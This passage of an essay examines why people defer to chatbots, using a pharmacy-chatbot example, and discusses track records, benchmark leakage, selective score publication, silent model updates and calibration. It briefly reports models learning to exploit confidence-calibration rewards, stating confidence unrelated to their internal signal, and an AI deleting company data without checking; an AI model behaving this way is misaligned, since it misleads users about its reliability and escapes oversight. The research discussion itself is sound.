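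In one of the five experiments, 310 people either had no help or could ask to see an answer from the model. They declined to answer 44% of the questions without help, but only 3% with the model available. In another, with 812 people and no money at stake, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Having an answer available seems to have convinced people that they knew enough to give one.

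In the same experiment, money helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Among participants with access to the model, those with money at stake consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for the others, and answered 17% correctly, compared with 10%. They still almost never declined to answer. In two later experiments, where a reminder of the stakes came before every question, people with access to the model declined 7% or 8% of the time, compared with about 40% for people without it.

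Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the model would get wrong, so the low accuracy in these experiments doesn't show how well people do with chatbots in general. Stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly. Participants couldn't know that this model was so bad at these questions, and someone who expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time has good reason to repeat its answer. The experiments do show that people don't readily notice when that expectation is wrong for the sort of question they are answering.

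### What happens when physicians ask

Experts should be better at resisting bad advice because they can check it against their own knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

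According to the digest NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. Those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice. But every physician in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether those with flawed recommendations would have done better without it.

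Chanda and colleagues did measure how physicians performed alone. They gave each of 46 physicians, most of them experienced dermatologists, 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering, each physician saw the answer from CORA, a language model assistant that looks up and cites medical literature. The physician judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change her own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

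The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate 64.6%, so these physicians were far from copying blindly. But both rates depended heavily on the citations:

| | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a citation supported it | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| Physician thought no citation supported it | 34.0% | 92.0% |

When physicians thought the citations supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and some physicians may have found a citation convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, careful people are supposed to check the evidence, and here checking it sometimes misled them.

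The same counts also complicate the argument that physicians should have deferred less. CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608. If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 36 more decisions. They would have lost all 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, but they would have corrected 171 wrong answers instead of 110.

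Other trials had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

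If a model is right more often than a person who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, she will therefore do better to copy it. We need track records to know how often current models are right, but on many medical questions they will easily be right more often than a member of the public. The finding that people defer to models doesn't by itself show that they defer too much.

This argument has limits. Exam-style questions include all the relevant facts, while a real patient may leave some out. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. Deferring more may not have helped them if they had left out details the model needed. A physician who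 always copied a model's answers would also stop catching the errors she now catches, and every physician who copied the same model would make the same mistakes.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) found that people readily followed a model's advice about personal issues, but that following it did no more for their well-being than casual conversation.

### The same advice under another name

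If people defer to human experts partly because experts are accountable, the same text might persuade them more when they think an expert wrote it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested medical answers with 300 members of the public, some written by doctors on an online health platform and some by a language model. Four physicians had checked which of the model's answers were accurate.

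In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, though they rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5. In the second, participants judged answers without knowing the source. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors', and its inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful.

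Participants in another experiment trusted the model's accurate answers more when told that a doctor had given them. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a similar effect. People rated the overall quality of AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher (*d* = 0.47) when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. Changing the label on advice written in an expert's style made comparatively little difference.

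The word "doctor" implies years of training as well as a licence that a regulator can take away, so either training or accountability could explain the higher ratings. These studies also measured opinions and intentions, so they don't show whether anyone would have taken the tablets.

### Why people defer

A better test would keep the advice and its accuracy the same and change only who answers for mistakes. For example, the pharmacy chain could show two groups of customers the same answers and the same error rate, but tell only one group that the chain would pay for any harm. If that group followed the chatbot more often, accountability would explain part of their deference.

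Very few experiments have varied accountability in even roughly this way. One is *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an ongoing registered trial at the Indian business school IIMB that began in October 2025 and should end in December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product, with or without an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how far participants trust the tool and the accountability for its errors. The trial tests only business forecasts, which are very different from a customer's question about her own medicine.

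*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about whether people see models as responsible. Participants divided responsibility between an adviser and the person who took the advice. When somebody had followed advice to be generous, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (37.5 against 35.0 on the study's scale). The gap should have been much larger if people thought an AI adviser couldn't bear any responsibility. But holding an adviser responsible afterwards is different from following its advice because it is responsible.

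The evidence that people defer because they expect accuracy is stronger. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In their third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback, and followed its right answers slightly more often. People seem to use evidence about a chatbot's accuracy when they get it, but the paracetamol customer got no feedback until she was in hospital. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of money.

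Ease also matters. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the model's answer appeared on the screen unrequested. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when no answer appeared. These participants had not sought out the model for its expertise on films. Ignoring its answer would have left them with the work of remembering the film or the discomfort of admitting that they couldn't.

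The model's answers may appeal to people partly because of how they are written. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues found the model's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. One doctor's reply about taping a footballer's fingers contains several misspellings and is hard to follow, while the model's reply is neat. Blanchard and colleagues also report that explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

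People in a hurry don't seem to defer to a chatbot more than others do, which suggests that saving effort isn't the only reason people defer. Shaw and Nave gave 485 participants puzzles and access to a chatbot, and limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the time limit opened the chat about as often as the others (50% and 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%). The comparison isn't perfect, since typing a question also uses up some of the 30 seconds.

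Current evidence suggests that people defer to models mostly because they expect the models to be right and because a clear answer is readily available. Accountability may contribute, particularly when a chatbot carries a familiar company's name. Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied the effect of such branding, and that direct studies of chatbots that speak for an organisation are rare. A customer who sees a pharmacy's logo on a chatbot may assume that a pharmacist has checked its answers, that the pharmacy will pay if they are wrong, or neither.

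General warnings do little to change people's behavior. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no notice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better. A notice that the pharmacy's chatbot often gets dosing intervals wrong might have led the customer to check the leaflet, though a chain that knew about this problem should have fixed the chatbot instead.

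### Whom people blame when a chatbot is wrong

People's views about accountability are easier to study after something has gone wrong. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when explaining who was responsible for an error. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people to rate a developer, a person and an AI system that had all contributed to a bad outcome. They blamed the developer most.

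Some people blame the model itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a harmful weight-loss plan or the deletion of a company's data. Each juror judged two cases, dividing the fault in each among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. Just over a third (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone.

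These jurors didn't seem to think the AI had a mind. The fault they assigned to it was at most weakly related to how far they thought AI systems could plan or feel, and two-thirds of all participants gave the AI systems they used the lowest possible ratings for feeling pain and for feeling pleasure. The jurors apparently had no trouble blaming a model, although Butlin and Viebahn deny that anyone can sanction one.

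Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another split it among the other three parties, roughly in proportion to their original shares. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her share of the fault, the third juror's change would have reduced her compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

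In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved at least some blame to the victim or the user. Many of these jurors may simply have scaled up the remaining shares, as the second juror did. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, jurors still moved extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). No group divided the fault twice without hearing the announcement about the AI, so some of the movement may only reflect people changing their minds.

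In these cases the user and the victim were different people, but the paracetamol customer both typed the question and took the tablets. A juror who wanted to blame the chatbot and couldn't might decide that the customer should have read the leaflet. Her compensation would then shrink because she had believed the chatbot.

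## Track records as a substitute

People defer to chatbots mostly because they expect the answers to be right, so knowing how often the answers are right would help them. A testimonial reliabilist may think they need nothing more. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind come close to this view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They want trust in AI systems to rest on properties that people can verify, starting with demonstrated competence. They add that a system can give justified outputs without having intentions or understanding the truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

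Goldman rated track records highly as evidence, and they ought to be easier to compile for models than for human experts. A pharmacist answers perhaps twenty questions about doses in a day, and nobody marks the answers, but a tester can put 10,000 questions to a chatbot overnight. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" raises nearly the same problem as choosing among human experts, and proposes reasoning about a model as if it were a human testifier. This approach works well for track records, because the model can be treated as a testifier with an unusually long record.

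### From past answers to the next one

A record is a good guide to the next answer if four things are true:

1. The source that answers now is the one that earned the record.
2. The new question is similar to the old ones.
3. Someone independent of the source checked the answers, and checked them correctly.
4. Whoever published the record didn't pick out the good results.

Suppose the pharmacy chain draws 300 questions at random from those its customers ask. A pharmacist who had no part in building the chatbot marks the answers, and all 300 are right. If the chatbot's true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean sheet is

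(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

When e is 1%, this comes to 4.9%. A chatbot that was wrong more than 1% of the time would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate of a chatbot that passes is about 1%. For any other number of answers with no mistakes, dividing 3 by that number gives roughly the right bound. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

At an error rate of 1%, a million customers would get 10,000 wrong answers. To lower the upper bound on the error rate to one in 10,000, the pharmacy chain would need about 30,000 test answers without a mistake. It could test a chatbot that many times, though this would be tedious, but it couldn't do the same with a pharmacist.

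The bound also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the 300 in the test. If just 15 of those were about how often to take a medicine, the bound for that kind of question is 18%. A chatbot that got one in ten of them wrong would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 15 right. Asking 30 questions in ten wordings each would also be a weaker test than asking 300 different questions. If the chatbot gives the same answer to all ten wordings of a question, the chain has tested it on only 30 questions, and the bound is nearly 10%.

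### Forecasting

The paracetamol limit is already published, so a right answer may show only that the model has seen it. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. The site Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI bots assign probabilities to outcomes, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots typically collect news and prompt one or more models for a forecast.

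In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with ten bots on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them, and chose the ten bots by their results on other questions. Choosing the ten that did best on the same 99 questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the next round by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

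Metaculus pointed out after the spring round that a statistical tie doesn't prove the teams are equal. The data were compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Someone with a single question might therefore have preferred the professionals, even though the average scores were close.

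The summer result also applies only to the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A company that sells a mediocre bot can't claim the record of the best ten by saying that "AI" now forecasts as well as professionals do.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a benchmark to compare models with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of the comparison is a snapshot from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in objecting, but the objection is fair because a record from 2024 is weak evidence of what those people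 could do now.

*The copier line* finds a different weakness in the same benchmark. Of 527 forecasters who saw a market price for the events, 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster who copied the price would have earned an excellent record without knowing anything about the events, and that record would not show how well they could forecast questions that have no market.

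Forecasting is where a track record comes closest to replacing accountability. Someone who wants the best available estimate of the probability of an election result can use a bot with a good record and lose little by having nobody to blame if the forecast is wrong.

### Right once and right every time

We usually assume that a person who can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones. A pharmacist who can explain a rare drug interaction surely knows the maximum dose of paracetamol. This assumption is less safe with models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies got the mug question wrong.

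The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get every variant right on repeated tries. Some of this drop would occur even if errors fell at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The 85.8% figure therefore doesn't measure a model's reliability on easy questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a typed question about tablets doesn't require.

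The result does affect how the pharmacy chain should test its chatbot. Asking each of 300 questions once is enough to estimate the chatbot's average error rate, but not to show that it answers any particular question reliably. If it gives the right paracetamol dose 97% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably see the right dose, but about 30,000 of the next million customers who ask will get a wrong one.

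### Leaked questions

A student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without understanding the subject. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for the same problem in four base models, which are text predictors that haven't yet been trained to be assistants. After answering a question from a standard test, the models were free to go on writing. The paper reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers, none of which it had been given. In one case it even reproduced a typing error.

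In this way it wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. Marking every leaked question wrong cut its average score over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. That penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less.

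Leaks also affect finished products. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular programming test. Every leading model the company examined could reproduce original solutions or exact problem details, so all of them had seen some of the test in training.

The marking was unreliable too. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Other benchmarks have faults too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed eight more benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

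Testers can look for memorised answers by changing the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate on 89 programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after such changes, although some of the changed tasks may have been harder. Memorisation is less of a problem for plain facts, since a customer who asks for the paracetamol limit is happy with a chatbot that has memorised it. It misleads her only if she takes the chatbot's success on that question as evidence that it will be right about a medicine that wasn't in the test.

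### Choosing which scores to publish

A record can also mislead even when every question is new and every answer is marked correctly. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that it let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the best score. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Yang and Chen (2026) note in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

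Suppose the pharmacy chain did the same with 27 versions of its chatbot, each of which gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. Any one version has a 4.9% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁷ ≈ 74%.

The chain could then publish a perfect score and withhold the other 26. A pharmacist can't select a result this way, because only one of him can take the exam. In practice, related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so extra attempts help less. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. If that held here, the chain would still have a 22% to 62% chance of a perfect score.

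Small differences in rank often mean little even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public leaderboard, and in 391 of them the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better. A pharmacy chain that pays more for the fourth-ranked model than for the fifth may be paying for a difference that is due to chance.

### The same name on a different model

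A clean test record from March is evidence about the version the chain tested in March. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that when a provider changes a model without announcing it, published evaluations may no longer describe the system in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

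Even a name that includes a release date may not always refer to the same unchanged model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o as a grader. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The paper treats a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but this is a single case, and outsiders can't inspect the model to confirm that it changed. The provider might not even consider such a change an update. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from drift in a model that its provider regards as the same throughout.

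The pharmacist's knowledge can go out of date too, but the model behind a chatbot can be replaced overnight while the chatbot keeps its name. However, the chain can retest a chatbot far more easily than a person. If it ran 300 new questions every week, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake from a version with a 1% error rate. The questions must be new each time, because if engineers fix each mistake and run the same 300 again, a perfect score shows only that they fixed those mistakes.

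### A good record and a wronged customer

A good track record does only one of the three jobs that accountability can do, which is to show a listener whom to believe. It often does this better than reputation or liability, because a tester can measure accuracy on dosing intervals separately from accuracy on everything else. But a record doesn't by itself make anyone careful. A company may work hard to improve a score it has to publish, but only because it fears losing customers or its good name, and leaked questions and private testing are easier ways to get the same score.

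A good record also doesn't help the customer in hospital. An upper bound of 1% on the error rate didn't guarantee that her answer would be right. If the chain adds her case to the 300, the record goes from no mistakes to one in 301, and the chatbot still looks very reliable. A pharmacist who gave 300 customers the right dose and the next one the wrong dose would still owe her an explanation and an apology, because he told her something false. The chatbot can't owe her anything, and the tester who marked its answers made no claim about hers. If she sued the chain for negligence, a good record could help its defence.

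## Calibrated confidence as a substitute

A track record gives a customer one figure for all of a chatbot's answers, but before she takes any tablets she needs to know how far to believe this one. A pharmacist gives her some idea when he says "I think so, but let me look it up". A chatbot could attach a percentage to each reply to show how confident it is. If it had given only 55% for its answer on the dosing interval for paracetamol, she might well have read the leaflet.

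The percentage is useful to her only if the source is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days they give a 70% chance of rain.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two pharmacists, Ruth and Sam, each answer 100 questions about unusual medicines and get 70 right. Ruth says she is 70% sure of every answer. Sam says he is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% sure of the other 50, of which 25 are right.

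Sam and Ruth are both perfectly calibrated, but Sam is more useful. A customer with time to look up 50 answers can choose the ones Sam doubted and catch 25 of his 30 mistakes. With Ruth's answers, the customer has to choose at random and will catch about 15 mistakes.

Sam is better than Ruth at discrimination, which means being surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Researchers measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ruth scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Sam scores about 0.74. A perfect source would score 1.

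The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Ruth's score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

Sam scores 0.09 on the answers he is sure of and 0.25 on the ones he doubts, which averages to 0.17.

Exaggerating makes the score worse. If a source states confidence p in an answer whose real chance of being right is a, its expected score is

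a(1 − a) + (p − a)².

The second term disappears only when p equals a. If Ruth claimed to be 90% sure of everything, she would score 0.25 instead of 0.21. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

A listener who knows a source's record can correct for bad calibration but not for bad discrimination. If a pharmacist is right only 70% of the time when she says "95%", the listener can read her "95%" as 70%. But if nothing the pharmacist says distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones, the listener can't tell which answers to trust.

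### Why models guess

Most tests of language models discourage them from admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the best score should guess rather than leave a blank. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Companies choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with versions that guess.

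They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. To set the threshold at t, the tester makes the penalty t/(1 − t), so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. The pharmacist does a similar sum when he weighs the trust he could lose against the benefit of being believed.

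The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film title. For a dose that could put someone in hospital, the pharmacy chain might want a threshold of 99%, which needs a penalty of 99.

The same team tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the instructions. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them.

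A simple remedy is to have a model answer twice and abstain if its answers conflict. In a test without any stated penalty, this cut the share of questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong from about 28% to 9%, but also cut the share it got right from 71% to 61%. Most customers would prefer the more cautious version, but that version would rank lower on a leaderboard that counted only right answers.

Scoring doesn't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a text predictor will get many facts wrong if they appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear just once, they expect it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is a more likely explanation for mistakes about a rare combination of medicines than for mistakes about the paracetamol limit, which appears in thousands of places.

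### How well recent models judge their own answers

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, found large differences in calibration between them. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90% or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one of the audit's two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.

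Across all six companies, 120 of the models' 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence above 80%, and only 15 came with one below 50%. A customer who checked only the answers below 50% would have missed 91% of the mistakes.

The pharmacy chain could correct GPT-5.6-sol's calibration by showing customers 82% wherever the model stated 98%. But in one condition the model gave 118 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or above and only five between 60% and 89%. After the correction, nearly every answer would carry the same number, much as Ruth's do, unless small differences in stated confidence, such as 96% against 99%, turned out to predict differences in accuracy.

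ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions. Some needed arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word from a famous book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. With four options per question, a source that guessed at random and admitted it by stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

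ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but their evidence for this is thin. Gemini was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right, and its Brier score was the same as Claude's to three decimal places. The comparison with a human volunteer is more revealing. The volunteer had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. A source that was right 70.5% of the time and always stated 70.5% would have scored 0.208, while the same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143. The volunteer therefore gained much more than Gemini from knowing which answers to doubt, though this was only one person, and the kiosk questions are easy to recognise as guesswork.

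Models can also misjudge what they will be able to do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received for estimating 10.3% on every problem.

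The selection probably exaggerates this overconfidence, because anyone who picks problems that look solvable will pick some whose difficulty they have underestimated. The model still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve. A mathematician could therefore use its estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not whether the whole project was worthwhile.

### Training models to state their confidence

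Ordinary training by reward can damage calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a text predictor, and Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI that shows it became less so after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a remedy. The model states a confidence with each answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If the answer's real chance of being right is a and the model states p, the expected reward works out as

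a² − (p − a)².

The model does best by stating its real chance of being right and by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. This training substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on types of questions outside the training data. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

If engineers rewarded calibration alone, a model could get a perfect Brier score by answering every question about doses with "a thousand tablets" and stating 0% confidence. Adding a reward for right answers removes this incentive only if the reward is large enough. When a model has an even chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt incurs a Brier penalty of 0.25, so the reward for a right answer must exceed 0.5 for the attempt to score better on average than a deliberately wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of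 reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed that models do learn to exploit some rewards of this general kind on realistic data.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), even a well-designed reward is an incentive for calibration, not a guarantee of it. A model learns from the questions in its training, but customers will ask different ones, and its calibration may not carry over to them.

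Another approach is to use information the model already has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal states so that stated confidence followed the signal, calibration improved a lot. If this holds for commercial models, a chatbot that writes "98%" may contain better information about its answer than it gives the customer. But probes for beliefs have sometimes picked up obedience instead of truth, so this signal needs to be checked for the same problem.

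### What listeners infer from confidence

People tend to assume that a speaker is calibrated until they learn otherwise. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later argued that listeners treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy only while they know nothing about how well the two go together.

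Pozzi and Mazzarella call this the "presumption of calibration". It is a sensible starting point with a pharmacist, who has reasons to avoid sounding surer than he is. Customers probably extend it to chatbots too and may find it hard to give up.

*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* tested this ability in adults and in children aged five and six. In the experiment, as described in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only about the fact she got right. Both then gave further testimony with confidence. Adults believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, but the children, and adults distracted by a second task, believed the one who had always been confident. A customer with a bad headache may judge testimony more like the distracted adults.

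Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of its confidence a model conveys to users. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users don't normally see. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

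The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, which is how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60, only a little better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but newer ones can have the same problem if they explain right and wrong answers equally fluently.

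Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the opening phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. A company could therefore give its users better information by changing the wording of the answers, without making the model more accurate.

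### Averages and hedges

A calibrated chatbot can still mislead a customer who asks only one kind of question. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right, so it is calibrated at that level. Of the 1,000 answers, 900 are about what a medicine is for, and 855 of those are right. The other 100 are about how often to take a medicine, and only 45 of those are right. A customer who asks how often to take her tablets would therefore get an answer with a stated confidence of 90% but a 45% chance of being right.

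The pharmacy chain could check calibration separately for dosing intervals, but some customers will always belong to a narrower group, such as people with liver disease who ask about dosing intervals. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) similarly argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a source may be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a particular case. They also think that generic disclaimers and low confidence are not enough, and that a system should tell users what to do about its limits. "Check the interval on the leaflet before you take any" would have helped the customer more than "I am 70% sure".

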